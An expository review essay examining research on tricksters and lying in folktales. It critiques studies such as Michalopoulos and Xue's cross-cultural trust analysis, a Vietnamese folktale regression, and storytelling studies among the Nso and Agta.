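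Berezkin rejects Radin's idea that the trickster is the oldest character in folklore, because tricksters are rare in Australia and typical examples are missing among the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa. In a 2026 article, he concluded that stories of animals tricking each other already existed when people settled the Americas, about 15,000 years ago, but that an earlier African origin remains unproven. His maps also leave a lot unexplained, since the geographical tendencies he considered most significant in an analysis of folktales across Eurasia accounted for only 18 per cent of the information in the data.

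### What is left for moral explanations

Berezkin found no link between the spread of trickster motifs and a people's environment, economy or social organisation. Tricksters who combine strength with weakness and good with bad are also missing from Oceania and eastern South America. This evidence counts against the idea that societies have tricksters because they need them. If every society needed a Coyote to teach its children or a Wakdjunkaga to relieve its tensions, such figures should appear everywhere.

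A need that exists everywhere can't explain why a character exists only in some places. It could still help explain why people who have the character keep telling stories about him, and how they use those stories. The maps can't rule that out, because they show which episodes people tell, not why. In a 2022 article on trickster episodes in Eurasia, Berezkin described himself as an archaeologist who traces the movement of ideas and does not look for meanings in culture.

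The moral explanations therefore work best as claims about particular tellers and listeners. Researchers can separately count how often tricksters are punished across the world, but Toelken could not have learned from such a count what Yellowman was doing. Hunters in Siberia and Yellowman, a Navajo grandfather in Utah, may have inherited the same old joke about a fool who loses his eyes. Yellowman was talking about his family's health, which became clear only when he was asked.

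## Tricksters punished and unpunished in the folklore of 958 peoples

Researchers can count how tricks turn out in stories from all over the world, even though they couldn't question every storyteller as patiently as Toelken questioned Yellowman. In *Folklore*, the economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) did this for the traditions of 958 peoples and compared the results with how much people trust each other today. In 2020, after the first version of the paper, they hired readers to judge the tricks, and they published the finished article in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in November 2021. They concluded that communities where tricksters are punished more often in stories are more trusting and more prosperous.

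### Berezkin's catalogue

Their data come from the catalogue that Yuri Berezkin has spent his career compiling. He started with the indigenous peoples of the Americas and later added the Old World. The October 2019 version covered 2,564 motifs and 958 peoples, whom he mostly distinguishes by language. He took the stories from 6,239 books and articles in 32 languages. In 2024, Shibasaki and colleagues put the catalogue at more than 3,000 motifs.

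Berezkin includes a motif only if he finds it among at least two peoples. A motif can be a single image or most of a plot. "The Kind and the Unkind Girls" is one motif in his catalogue, present in 169 traditions. All 700 European versions that Ross and his colleagues compared would count as that motif. About half the motifs concern adventures and tricks, and the rest deal with topics such as the origin of the earth, the sky and death.

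Berezkin's coverage is much less lopsided than Thompson's. Thompson's index has roughly 8,000 motifs from Ireland and 36 from the Guarani of South America, while Berezkin has 268 from Ireland and 82 from the Guarani.

For each people, Berezkin records only whether a motif is present, so a widely told story counts the same as one that a collector heard once. He also does not try to identify a story's moral. This approach suits his research into how ideas travelled. Berezkin (2022), in *The motif as an ideal type, or Trickster episodes in Eurasian folklore*, writes that people copy ideas unconsciously. If so, a story's presence is poor evidence that its tellers approve of what happens in it.

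The summaries are also very short. In *World mythology and folklore*, the online edition of the catalogue, Berezkin and Duvakin summarize "The old sun" in one sentence, saying that another sun, usually less kindly or less powerful, existed before the present one.

Michalopoulos and Xue first checked whether the catalogue reflects facts about the peoples in it. On average, 0.16 per cent of a people's motifs mention earthquakes, compared with 0.3 per cent among peoples living within 100 kilometres of an earthquake zone. Farming peoples have more motifs about crops, and peoples with chiefs or kings above village level have more about royalty. These checks are reassuring, but it is harder to check whether the catalogue reflects a people's norms, because a motif's summary names an earthquake but usually doesn't mention disapproval of a liar.

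### 281 tricks and about fifteen readers

To find tricks, Michalopoulos and Xue searched the summaries for "cheat", "deceive", "trick" and related words, such as "betray" and "hoax", and found 281 motifs. They count anyone who cheats in a single episode as a trickster, and most of these characters are not recurring figures like Coyote or Anansi.

The search probably missed some liars. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2019, Michalopoulos and Xue used the story of the honest woodsman and the golden axe as an example of a motif. Its English summary includes a second man whose false claim gets him nothing, but it contains none of the search words. The researchers also searched a machine translation of the Russian summaries and may have found the story there. If not, they left out one of the clearest cases of a liar who fails.

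They then paid US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to read the summaries. About 15 workers read each motif and chose one of four answers, and the researchers used the most common one. "Antisocial" covered absurd, obscene or deceiving behavior.

| Readers' answer | Motifs | Share of the 224 antisocial motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisocial | 57 | Set aside |
| Antisocial, and the character succeeds | About 103 | 46% |
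| Antisocial, and the character fails or suffers punishment | About 81 | 36% |
| Antisocial, but the summary gives no outcome | 46 | 21% |

Some motifs were easy to classify. In one told by 26 peoples, an impostor takes credit for a hero's deeds until a powerful woman from another world finds the real hero and punishes the impostor. Every reader classified this as failure or punishment. Readers disagreed about a motif found mainly in the Americas, with 78 per cent choosing success and 22 per cent saying the summary gave no outcome.

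The three shares add up to more than 100 per cent because of ties. Two answers were equally common for 22 of the 281 motifs, and Michalopoulos and Xue counted each of these motifs under both. Only about six of the ties can have been between two outcomes, given how far the total exceeds 100 per cent. In the rest, readers presumably disagreed about whether the behavior was antisocial at all.

Tricksters succeed more often than they fail, by about five to four. The margin is small, but it should surprise anyone who believes that liars in folktales regularly come to a bad end. The count gives a motif told by two peoples the same weight as one told by two hundred.

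The four answers leave out much that matters for a norm. A girl who fools a man-eating ogre and a man who robs his brother would both count as successful. The answers also group a clumsy cheat whose plan fails with one whom the community catches and punishes, although the clumsy cheat may be there only to make people laugh.

Each motif also has one label worldwide. In "The Master Thief", the thief wins a bride in Norway and goes into exile in the Grimms' version. If one summary in the catalogue covers two such endings, both peoples get the same label. The study therefore compares countries only by which motifs they have, and misses differences in how their tellers end the same motif.

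The workers seem to have been reasonably careful. Michalopoulos and Xue included a test item about a sun that rides a snail in summer and a bird in winter, with an instruction in the middle to select "not antisocial", and replaced the answers of anyone who got it wrong. They report no overall figure for how well the workers agreed. The typical worker took about 25 seconds per motif, which is long enough to read a sentence or two, but a description that short contains little information.

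The readers earned 8 to 13 cents a judgement, or perhaps 340 to 550 dollars in total. Other researchers could repeat the work cheaply and add the missing questions, such as who the dupe was and whether he deserved to be tricked.

### The country score

Michalopoulos and Xue then turned the labels into a score for each country by combining the traditions of the peoples living there, weighted by each people's share of the population in 2000. For countries such as the United States and Australia, they used the folklore of the places the inhabitants' ancestors came from.

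Their explanation of the score appears to have the subtraction backwards. They write that they took the punished motifs away from the unpunished ones. Tricksters who got away with it would then push a country's score up. But the average score is −2.5 per cent, and they interpret this to mean that tricksters usually do get away with it. They also describe Bahrain, which has the highest score at 4.2 per cent, as a place whose stories mostly punish antisocial behavior. An appendix table labels the measure as the rate at which such behavior is "punished versus not". The results make sense only if the calculation was:

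score = (punished motifs − unpunished motifs) ÷ all motifs

Togo has the lowest score, −11.3 per cent. Angola, Haiti, Burkina Faso, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Myanmar are also near the bottom, while Sri Lanka, Denmark and the Netherlands are near the top.

"Unpunished" includes the motifs whose outcome the readers could not determine. Suppose a people has 200 motifs, and tricksters suffer in eight, succeed in nine and meet an unknown end in four. The score is (8 − 13) ÷ 200, or −2.5 per cent. Without the four unclear motifs it would be (8 − 9) ÷ 200, or −0.5 per cent. Some of the tricksters whose end is unknown may suffer later in the tale, after Berezkin's summary stops, so the average of −2.5 per cent is weaker evidence of successful cheating than Michalopoulos and Xue suggest.

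Dividing by all motifs also gives a people with no deception motifs a score of zero, which is above average, so it looks stricter with tricksters than most. If a collector recorded a hundred more stories about the stars from a people with a negative score, that score would move closer to zero, even though the people's tricksters fared no differently. The researchers excluded peoples with fewer than five motifs from their comparisons between groups, which removes the most extreme cases but not the general problem.

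### Trust and income

Michalopoulos and Xue compared the score with several measures of trust and prosperity.

| Measure | Cases | Basic result | Closer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, World and European Values surveys | 104 countries | Higher score, more trust | Still clear within continents |
| Trust, Global Preference Survey | 76 countries | Higher score, more trust | Less certain within continents |
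| Income per head in 2010 | 160 countries | Higher score, higher income | About half as strong within continents |
| Trust among immigrants' children in Europe | 6,554 people | Higher score, more trust | Still clear after adjusting for age, sex, health and religion |
| Income among immigrants' children in Europe | 4,720 people | No clear link | Clear after the same adjustments |
| Light at night around a people's home area | 942 peoples | Higher score, more light | Less certain within countries |
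| Historical size of local communities | 578 peoples | Higher score, larger communities | Less certain within countries |

The first row shows the main result. When a country's score is one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out a set of numbers is), trust is about 0.35 standard deviations higher. The researchers estimate that differences in the score account for roughly a fifth of the differences in trust between countries, which is a strong relationship for such a crude measure.

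The score predicts trust in two separate surveys, which counts in its favour because the surveys agree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.49. Michalopoulos and Xue had earlier used software to search thousands of words in the motifs for those that best predicted trust. The software picked "privacy" and "satisfy" for one survey and "resign" and "pour" for the other, so they turned to human readers.

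A country whose score is one percentage point higher has, on average, an income per head about 23 per cent higher, or about 12 per cent higher when compared with countries on the same continent. The drop suggests that much of the first figure reflects broad differences between continents, such as Africa and Europe, which have many causes besides folklore.

Comparing countries can't separate the effect of stories from the effects of everything else about a place. Danes may trust each other because Danish courts and police work well. Michalopoulos and Xue therefore studied adults in Europe who were born in the country where they live, to two parents from the same foreign country. Those living in the same country have the same courts and police, but their parents came from places with different folklore. The parents came from 117 countries, and respondents whose parents' countries had higher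 scores were more trusting.

This is the best evidence in the study, at least for trust. Michalopoulos and Xue also report that the children of parents from high-scoring countries earn more, but that result is shaky because it depends on a smaller group of 4,720 people and is statistically significant only after the researchers adjust for age, sex, health and religion.

The results for individual peoples are weaker too. In Afghanistan, stories of the Nuristani, whom Berezkin lists as Kafirs, punish tricksters more often than not, while those of a group of Pamir-speaking peoples more often leave them unpunished. The Nuristani area is brighter at night, and night-time light is a common stand-in for wealth where income figures don't exist. Across all the peoples, though, a score one standard deviation higher goes with only about 0.08 standard deviations more light when peoples are compared within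 the same country. The researchers measured light within 200 kilometres of the centre of each people's territory, so the areas measured for neighbouring peoples often overlap heavily.

Michalopoulos and Xue found similar patterns for other attitudes. People are less willing to take risks in countries where stories more often show contests and challenges ending in harm. Where stories show men as dominant and women as submissive and domestic, fewer women are in the labour force. The agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, but all three findings depend on the same catalogue and the same kind of quick reading, so they could share the same faults.

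### Do punished tricksters mean that people trust each other?

One could just as well have predicted the opposite result. Villagers who live among cheats have the most reason to tell stories that frighten cheats off, while people who trust their neighbours can safely enjoy a charming rogue. Michalopoulos and Xue themselves ask whether many punished tricksters would indicate a high-trust or a low-trust society. They answer that stories reflect the way of life a community has settled into, so people who don't tolerate cheating will tell stories in which cheats lose.

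Psychologists have had much the same argument about real punishment. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, Balliet and Van Lange describe two views of how trust affects punishment's ability to make people contribute to a common fund. One is that punishment works best where trust is low, because people there expect others to contribute only if they have a strong incentive. The other is that it works best where trust is high, because people there can count on each other.

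The positive link with trust counts against a simple version of the deterrence idea, in which people who distrust each other now have the most warnings in their stories. Still, deterrence may have worked over generations. Perhaps people once told such stories because cheating was common, the stories discouraged it, and their descendants became more honest and kept the stories. A single set of surveys from recent decades can't distinguish this from the explanation that Michalopoulos and Xue prefer.

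Another difficulty is that the standard survey question, whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful, concerns other people's honesty and not the respondent's own. A child who keeps hearing stories in which the fox gets away with cheating could reasonably grow up less trusting without thinking any better of cheating. That would produce the correlation that Michalopoulos and Xue found, but the child would have learned prudence, not tolerance of deceit. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether people from traditions in which tricksters more often go unpunished cheat more or mind cheating less.

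### Neighbours and collectors

People borrow stories from their neighbours, but they also trade with them, marry them and often share a religion or a ruler. If two neighbouring countries both have trusting citizens and folktales in which tricksters fail, they may be closer to one piece of evidence than two, and the 104 countries would amount to fewer than 104 independent cases. Michalopoulos and Xue partly allowed for this when comparing peoples, by treating those in the same language family as related, but they treated each country as a separate case.

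They tested directly whether peoples borrowed motifs about nature from their neighbors. The share of crop motifs in the nearest people's folklore helped to predict a people's own share, but the quality of the farmland mattered almost as much after accounting for this. They report no such test for tricksters, where it would be more useful, because a people can see for itself whether corn grows but may have taken its tales of tricksters who succeed or fail from its neighbors.

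Collectors are another source of bias. The typical people in the catalogue has about 62 motifs, but the Russians have 598 and the Yeyi of Botswana have one. Many early collectors were missionaries, who may have preferred stories in which liars suffer, or at least heard more of them from villagers who wanted to please. Michalopoulos and Xue adjusted for the number of publications on each people and the date of the earliest, but those adjustments don't correct for collectors' preferences.

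The country comparison adjusts only for these and for continent. Government, schooling and religion could all affect both the stories and the trust. For example, peoples in the study who believed in a high god concerned with human conduct also have more motifs that mention punishment. Such a religion might spread stories about punished wrongdoers and separately build trust by bringing strangers together in the same congregations.

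### Did anybody hear the stories?

Michalopoulos and Xue mostly avoid claiming that stories cause trust. They write that folklore may be "one of the vehicles" by which norms pass from parents to children. But they also describe trusting people as having grown up listening to stories in which tricksters fail, although the European survey did not record whether the 6,554 respondents' parents told them any traditional stories. The researchers assigned each person a folklore based on where the parents were born. Someone whose parents left Angola could have learned caution from hearing what happened to them there, without hearing any trickster stories.

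In the World Bank's *On folklore and ‘Folklore’ (QJE, forthcoming)*, the social scientist Michael Woolcock welcomed Michalopoulos and Xue's paper as innovative but described its approach as "a mile wide and an inch deep". He left the statistics to others and asked how old stories would shape present-day outcomes and what the stories mean to the people who tell them. He also noted that colonial governments had partly justified their rule by arguing that some peoples were poor because of how they understood the world. He did not think Michalopoulos and Xue wanted anyone to rewrite other people's stories, but he worried about how others might use such findings.

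Woolcock's question about mechanism is the more serious one for anyone who wants to use this study as evidence that folktales teach honesty. The study documents depiction well and reward roughly, but it has no evidence of endorsement, and its only evidence of adoption is a survey answer about strangers. The correlation is still worth explaining, because if folktales had nothing to do with how people regard each other, we would not expect the fate of tricksters to predict trust among people born after their parents emigrated.

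Other economists have kept more of the text. In *folklore and moral foundations*, they search a collection of folktales for moral vocabulary, using word lists that include one they compiled for liberty and oppression. Full tales include their endings, but word lists can't show who lied to whom, or whether a son lied to save his mother or to rob her. To find that out, somebody has to read the tales and record the reason for each lie.

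## Lying and its outcome in 307 Vietnamese folktales

Vuong, Ho and colleagues (2020), a team based in Hanoi, studied 307 Vietnamese folktales in *On how religions could accidentally incite lies and violence*. They recorded whether the main character of each tale lies and how the story ends for that character. They did not record why the characters lie, but they did record whether each one lives by Buddhist, Confucian or Taoist values, which gives some idea of what sort of person is lying.

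Most of the 307 tales come from a modern collection or from popular websites. The rest come from older books of strange tales, which Confucian scholars at court probably wrote down. The team turned the tales into 345 rows of data, giving a tale more than one row when its main characters meet different ends. In the Vietnamese "Cinderella", for example, the heroine Tam has one row and her rival Cam has another.

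Each row consists of yes-or-no answers, including whether the character lies and whether he or she uses violence. Separate answers record whether the character's behavior expresses Confucian values, such as loyalty to the king and devotion to parents; Buddhist values, such as a belief in karma, the principle that people's deeds come back to them; and Taoist values, such as spontaneity and closeness to nature. The row also records whether a supernatural being, such as a god or fairy, or a human, such as a king, steps in. The last answer is the outcome, which the data's documentation, bayesvl's *Legends345*, describes as a happy ending for the main character.

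### From coefficients to chances

In the simplest analysis, which uses only lying and violence, a character who does neither has about a 78 per cent chance of a good ending, and a character who lies has about a 67 per cent chance. The effect of lying is uncertain, since its 89 per cent interval (the range with an 89 per cent chance of containing the true value, according to the model) just reaches zero. If the estimate is right, about two liars in three still end well. A child who heard all these tales might learn that lying is risky, but not that liars always come to a bad end. That fits reasonably well with the worldwide count, in which tricksters succeed slightly more often than they fail.

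The full analysis adds an adjustment for liars who show each kind of value, and does the same for violent characters. The working paper that came before the published article, Vuong, Ho and colleagues (2019), *On how religions could accidentally incite lies and violence*, lists the coefficients. To turn them into a probability, one adds up those that apply to a character to get a score, s, and then calculates:

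chance of a good ending = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

The starting score is 1.20 for a character who neither lies nor uses violence and gets no outside help. Lying takes away 1.05.

| Character | Score | Chance of a good ending |
|---|---|---|
| Does not lie | 1.20 | 77% |
| Lies and shows none of the three values | 1.20 − 1.05 = 0.15 | 54% |
| Lies and shows Buddhist values | 0.15 + 0.70 = 0.85 | 70% |
| Lies and shows Confucian values | 0.15 + 1.47 = 1.62 | 83% |
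| Lies and shows Taoist values | 0.15 + 2.23 = 2.38 | 92% |

On these figures, a Confucian liar does better than a character who tells no lies. The 95 per cent interval for the Confucian adjustment runs from 0.21 to 2.86, so with the other coefficients held fixed, the chance of a good outcome could be anywhere from 59 to 95 per cent. The Taoist figure is larger but less certain. Its interval runs from −0.41 to 5.85, which includes zero, so Taoist values may make no difference to how liars fare. In the working paper, the team still presented Taoist lying as bringing a good outcome, but in the published article they called the effect ambivalent and kept only the Confucian claim.

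Outside help makes little difference, raising the starting score from 1.20 to 1.35, or from 77 to 79 per cent. This is surprising in a tradition where so many gods and fairies step in. However, the team combined all such interventions into one variable, so a god who punishes the main character would count the same as one who rescues them.

Vuong and colleagues suggest that Confucian tales tolerate lying because a lie can serve social order and loyalty to king and family, which Confucianism values. If so, the tales would contain a conditional norm, under which a son may lie to protect his father but not to enrich himself.

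### Tolerated lies or likeable liars?

The coefficients can't show this, because the model has no separate terms for the three sets of values. In the model, Confucian values affect the ending only if the character lies or is violent. A loyal, devoted character who never lies gets the same 77 per cent as a selfish one who never lies. If virtuous characters generally do well in these tales, as one would expect, that effect can appear only in the adjustments for liars and violent characters.

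Some invented figures show how this could happen:

| | Does not lie | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Shows Confucian values | 95% end well | 83% end well |
| Does not show them | 65% end well | 54% end well |

In this imaginary tradition, lying lowers the chance of ending well by 12 percentage points for Confucian characters and 11 for everyone else, so Confucian liars get no special leniency. If two in five of the characters who don't lie show Confucian values, 77 per cent of all characters who don't lie end well. A model built like the team's would then produce almost exactly the published coefficients, including a large bonus for Confucian lying, even though there is no such bonus in these tales.

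In *bayesvl*, a guide to the software the team wrote for such analyses, Vuong and La (2019) first consider a simple formula that avoids this fault by giving each set of values its own term. The model they then build leaves those terms out. Since the data are public, anyone could put them back and see whether the Confucian bonus remains.

The problem is worse because Cam and other villains have their own rows. Villains in folktales often lie and often lose, but they may lose because they are cruel or greedy rather than because they lied. A "yes" for Confucian values may then do little more than separate heroes from villains. The difference between the 83 per cent and the 54 per cent for other liars would partly reflect what happens to good and wicked characters in general.

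### What the coders had to decide

Whether a character lies is usually easier to judge than whether the behavior expresses Confucian values, because the same act can fit several teachings. The team told coders to judge from context, so self-discipline counted as Buddhist if the character wanted good karma and as Confucian if he wanted to become a gentleman. Coders also had to decide which teaching dominated the tale's message before they coded the character's values. By then they knew how the story ended, and a character who ends up happy and respected easily looks virtuous. That alone could produce a link between values and good endings. The coders were trained and checked one another's entries, which would catch individual mistakes but not a bias they all shared.

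The analysis also divides 345 rows into many small groups. The wide interval for Taoist liars suggests that the tales contain only a handful of them, nearly all of whom end well. One or two more who ended badly could change the estimate a great deal.

In the published article, the team checked this by comparing how well four models would predict rows they had not seen, using four ways of weighing the models. The full model came last every time. The simple model, with only lying and violence, came first in three comparisons, and a model of lying and its interaction with the three teachings came first in the other. Two rows also had so much influence on the full model that the check was unreliable for them. The team warned about overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in a small data set, but still featured the interactions in the article's title and conclusions.

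Liars in these tales therefore probably do somewhat worse than other characters. The famous result, that Confucian liars are an exception, remains uncertain.

### The robber and the monk

The paper's first example is a popular story about the coucal, a bird of the cuckoo family. A robber who has killed people repents, cuts open his chest and offers his heart to the Buddha. A monk who has been chaste all his life promises to deliver it but fails. The robber fares better than the monk, who goes looking for the missing heart, never reaches enlightenment and turns into a coucal.

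Vuong and colleagues find it puzzling that storytellers in a tradition known for non-violence kept such a bloody scene. They connect it with another result. Violence alone lowers the score by 0.62, but Buddhist values add 2.55 for a violent character, which brings the chance of a good ending to 96 per cent. They argue that ordinary people understood karma roughly as "an eye for an eye", so violence could look like justice.

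That doesn't fit the coucal story very well, because the robber's last act of violence is against himself and nobody is retaliating against him. It makes more sense as a story about repentance and promises. The robber gives up everything to make amends, while the chaste monk breaks his promise to a dying man. Keeping a promise is a prosocial norm, and here it counts for more than a lifetime of chastity. But the data have no column for broken promises. A researcher who saw only the yes-or-no answers would probably find a violent Buddhist who ends well and a peaceful one who ends badly, and conclude that the tale favours violence.

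The team also writes that none of the three teachings explicitly forbids lying. This is wrong about Buddhism, whose five basic precepts for lay people include one against false speech. The mistake matters because the team describes its results as a double standard, which depends on knowing what each teaching requires.

The article's title also goes further than its data by claiming that religions could "incite" lies. The data cover characters and endings but not the people who heard the tales.

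### Values named in German, Italian and Portuguese tales

Another approach is to count the values that tales mention by name. Morollon Diaz-Faes, Ribeiro Murteira and Ruskov (2024), in *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales*, took 30 tales each from German, Italian and Portuguese collections, all in English translations of the 1880s. They drew up a list of words, grouped the synonyms and linked each group to one of ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, conformity and power. A program then tagged every occurrence of the listed words, finding 1,840 in the German tales, 1,808 in the Italian and 1,439 in the Portuguese.

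Four groups account for about three-fifths of the German matches and four-fifths of the Italian and Portuguese ones:

- mothers and fathers, counted as benevolence
- brothers and sisters, also counted as benevolence
- love, marriage, husbands and wives, again counted as benevolence
- kings, queens and the word "lawful", which the article links to power in one place and to conformity in another

The group for honesty, which also includes the word "confidence", has only about a dozen matches in all 90 tales.

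Morollon Diaz-Faes and colleagues conclude that the three traditions share values such as benevolence and conformity, and that this hints at a common European cultural memory. But most of their matches are words for characters. By this method, the widow in "Mother Holle" adds to the tale's benevolence score whenever the narrator calls her a mother, even when she sends a girl down a well. "Puss in Boots" would also score highly because it has a king, brothers and a wedding, and the cat's lies would not lower its score. The researchers deliberately included negative references, such as stepmothers, because they considered the lack of a value to be a reference to it. That is reasonable for finding out which subjects come up, but it means a high count can't show approval of a value.

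They also used software that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. Words for piety and compassion clustered together in the Italian and Portuguese tales but not in the German ones, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Catholicism. But each country's tales came to only about 45,000 to 60,000 words and had a different English translator, so a few tales or one translator's habits could have produced the difference.

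The method is more convincing where the researchers went back and read the tales. They had expected "faith" to mean religious devotion but found it meant loyalty, as in the Grimms' "Faithful Johannes", so they moved the word to another group.

They recorded no endings, so their counts can't show whether the tales reward the values they name. They do cite the fairy-tale scholar Jack Zipes, who argued that the Grimms' heroes mostly look after themselves and seek wealth, and help others only when they expect to gain. Yet the German tales have the most matches for generosity (99) and helping (93). If Zipes is right, the tales with the most words for kindness are also tales in which heroes are kind because they expect to gain. A tale can also reward a value without naming it, as the fable of the honest woodsman would if the narrator never used the word "honesty".

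### Seventy-seven Hungarian tales

Papp and Walter (2026), in *Hungarian Folktales*, planned to code the 77 tales in a well-known anthology by the writer Gyula Illyés on twelve variables, including the main character's sex, goal and outcome, whom the character mainly tries to help, and the adjective that best describes him or her. This coding could have connected values to endings, but the tales were too varied to code this way, so Papp and Walter instead sorted each tale into a single genre.

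They counted 32 fairy tales, 19 silly or trickster tales, 8 hero tales, 7 animal tales, 6 legends and 5 realistic tales. When they sorted some of the tales again three months later, the reliability was only about 0.50. That is low for a choice among six genres, and a judgement about a character's values would probably be harder to repeat. This is a reason for caution about the Vietnamese data, whose coders made several such judgements for every row.

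The genre counts also depend on what collectors liked. The Hungarian folklorist Gyula Ortutay thought collectors had favoured fairy tales over short comic stories, though people remembered more of the comic ones. If he was right, an anthology in which a quarter of the tales are silly or about tricksters probably understates how much trickery Hungarians heard.

One recurring theme Papp and Walter noted is the saying *jó tett helyébe jót várj*, which means that one good deed deserves another. In many of the tales, a hero is kind to an old person or an animal and later gets help in return.

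But one of the animal tales they summarise breaks this rule. A bear threatens to eat a poor farmer and his cows. A fox offers to save them in exchange for nine hens and a rooster, and imitates hunters' horns until the frightened bear hides in a sack, where the farmer kills it with an axe. When the fox comes for the birds the next morning, the farmer barks like a dog and scares him away. The farmer keeps his poultry, has plenty of bear meat and is proud of himself.

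Papp and Walter read this as praise for resourcefulness and for surviving by cleverness. That reading fits the farmer's trick on the bear, which was about to eat him, but not his trick on the fox. By then he is safe, and the trick only gets him out of a debt to the animal that saved his life. Arkhipova and Kozmin found that helping usually ends badly for the helper in animal tales, as it does for the fox. An audience could hear the saying in one story and cheer for the farmer in the next, perhaps because they didn't think it applied to foxes.

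## What tellers intend and what listeners take up: the Agta, the Nso and experiments with children

A printed anthology can't show whether a Hungarian grandmother told the story of the farmer and the fox as a lesson in cleverness or as a joke. Elsewhere, some researchers have asked tellers what they mean by their stories, and others have tested whether children behave differently after hearing one.

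### Playing dead and lying to the king

Wiysahnyuy and Valentine (2023), in *Folktales as indigenous pedagogic tools for educating school children*, interviewed 15 parents and 20 primary-school teachers in Kumbo, the capital of the Nso kingdom in north-west Cameroon. Most of the parents told their children folktales, often after dinner, and some explained what a particular tale was for. Three of the tales involve deception.

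| Deceiver | Deceit | Dupe | Outcome | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rice farmer | He lays an animal's intestines on his stomach and plays dead | The birds that eat his rice | He catches them, and his farm is safe | The farmer was wise |
| The tortoise | He lies to the king every day to win favours | The king | He goes to prison, begs forgiveness, and promises never to lie again | Lying is a sin |
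| A child | He invents a rule about preparing maize seed so that he can eat it, then dresses up as a masquerade to scare villagers off their farms and take their crops | His parents and the villagers | The villagers catch him and kill him | Work hard, and don't deceive or steal |

The parents stated the first two lessons themselves, so we need not infer their endorsement from the plot. The third is Wiysahnyuy and Valentine's interpretation. One parent admires a man for faking his death, while another uses the tortoise to teach children not to lie. The most likely reason for the difference is that a farmer may deceive birds that eat his crop, but nobody may deceive a king, a parent or a neighbour. Perrault's cat also plays dead to catch game, but then lies to a king, which the parent who uses the tortoise story would presumably call a sin.

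The deceivers' motives also differ. The farmer is protecting his own food, whereas the tortoise wants favours and the child wants other people's crops. A tale about a man who lies to the king to save his own field would help show which difference matters. The first parent may also not think of playing dead as lying.

Another family might tell the tortoise's story for a different purpose. Its title means "wiser than the king", which would suit a teller who liked the tortoise, and he is punished with only a few days in prison. The parents in the study sent their children to three church schools, the only primary schools open in central Kumbo during a political conflict, so the word "sin" may come as much from Christian teaching as from Nso tradition.

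The parent who tells the tortoise story always asks the children afterwards what they have learned, which lets the parent correct a child who took the tortoise's side. But a child who answers "don't tell lies" may only have worked out what the parent wants to hear. Among the Oku, who live in the same part of Cameroon, older children now tell the tales to younger ones without adults, and the child who tells the story also states its moral.

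### Storytellers and rice

The Agta are a people of the north-eastern Philippines who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering. In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) asked three Agta elders for stories they normally tell children and each other. The elders told four stories over three nights, and none of the characters is an Agta.

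| Story | What happens | Norms the researchers saw in it |
|---|---|---|
| The sun and the moon | A male sun and a female moon fight over who should light the sky, prove equally strong, and agree to take turns | Equality and cooperation between the sexes |
| The wild pig and the seacow | Two friends like to race. When the seacow hurts his legs, the pig carries him to the sea, so that one can race on land and the other in the water | Friendship and cooperation |
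| The monkey and the giant | A giant threatens to eat some animals camping by a river. The monkey tricks him into a cave where they have hidden bee and ant nests, and he dies | Cooperation and social equality |
| The winged ant | An ant looks for friends who have wings, but they all turn her away. The other ants welcome her back | Social equality and group cohesion |

"The monkey and the giant", which the elders tell to children, is a clear case of rewarded deception. It would fit the rule the Nso tales suggest, since the giant attacks anyone who comes near the river and the monkey lies to protect his friends. His friends congratulate him but remind him that an eagle could still carry him off, so his cleverness doesn't entitle him to look down on anybody.

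The researchers chose the norms they used to label the stories, and the elders might have chosen others. The winged ant snubs her own kind, returns only when no one else will accept her, and becomes the ants' queen. Smith and colleagues classify this story as being about equality, but a listener could conclude that ants with wings deserve to rule.

Smith and colleagues also collected 89 stories from seven forager societies and classified about 70 per cent of them as stories about social behavior, which prescribe norms or tell people what to expect of each other. This category is very broad, and its size doesn't show how often the honest or generous character does best.

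Forager storytellers seem to want their listeners to learn something. Scalise Sugiyama (2017), in *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies*, points out that tellers change their voices, repeat important passages and check that people are following, much as adults do when they teach small children. Crow listeners had to answer "yes" after every sentence or two, and the teller stopped when nobody answered. Such replies show that listeners are awake but don't show whether they agree, and even the laughter at Yellowman's Coyote could be interpreted in more than one way. Scalise Sugiyama also quotes a report that young people remembered moral precepts more easily from tales than from their parents' direct admonitions.

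To test whether storytelling goes with better behavior, Smith and colleagues asked 297 Agta in 18 camps to name the best storytellers in their camp. They then had 290 adults play a game for rice. Each player saw photographs of up to ten other people from the camp and received one token for each photograph. A token was worth 125 grams of rice, roughly a meal. Players decided in private whether to keep each token or give it to someone in the photographs. On average, they kept 63 per cent of their tokens.

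People gave away more rice in camps with more good storytellers. The researchers measured this by the share of the camp that named the average person as a good storyteller, which ranged from 3 to 21 per cent. For each extra percentage point, the share of rice given away was about 2.2 points higher, which implies a gap of nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest camps. That would be a huge effect, but the estimate is rough because there were only 18 camps. The true increase per percentage point could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.8 points.

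Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational". Close-knit camps might both tell more stories and share more food. The researchers allowed for the size of each camp and how closely its members were related, and in 11 camps they also allowed for how often people spent time together. These checks help, but the way they measured storytelling allows another explanation. People could name as many storytellers as they liked. In some camps everybody named someone, while in one camp more than 60 per cent named nobody. The researchers took this to reflect real differences in skill, but people who think well of their neighbours may both name more of them and give them more rice.

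No one recorded which stories the admired tellers told, either. The study's definition of storytelling includes jokes and anecdotes about everyday life, so someone who never told "The sun and the moon" could still count as one of the best storytellers in camp.

The study gives better evidence that the Agta value storytellers. The researchers asked 291 people whom they would most like to live with. After adjusting for kinship, age and other skills, the odds of choosing a skilled storyteller were almost twice the odds of choosing someone else. A reputation for fishing raised the odds by only half. Skilled storytellers also received more rice in the game and had, on average, about 0.5 more living children than others of the same age and sex.

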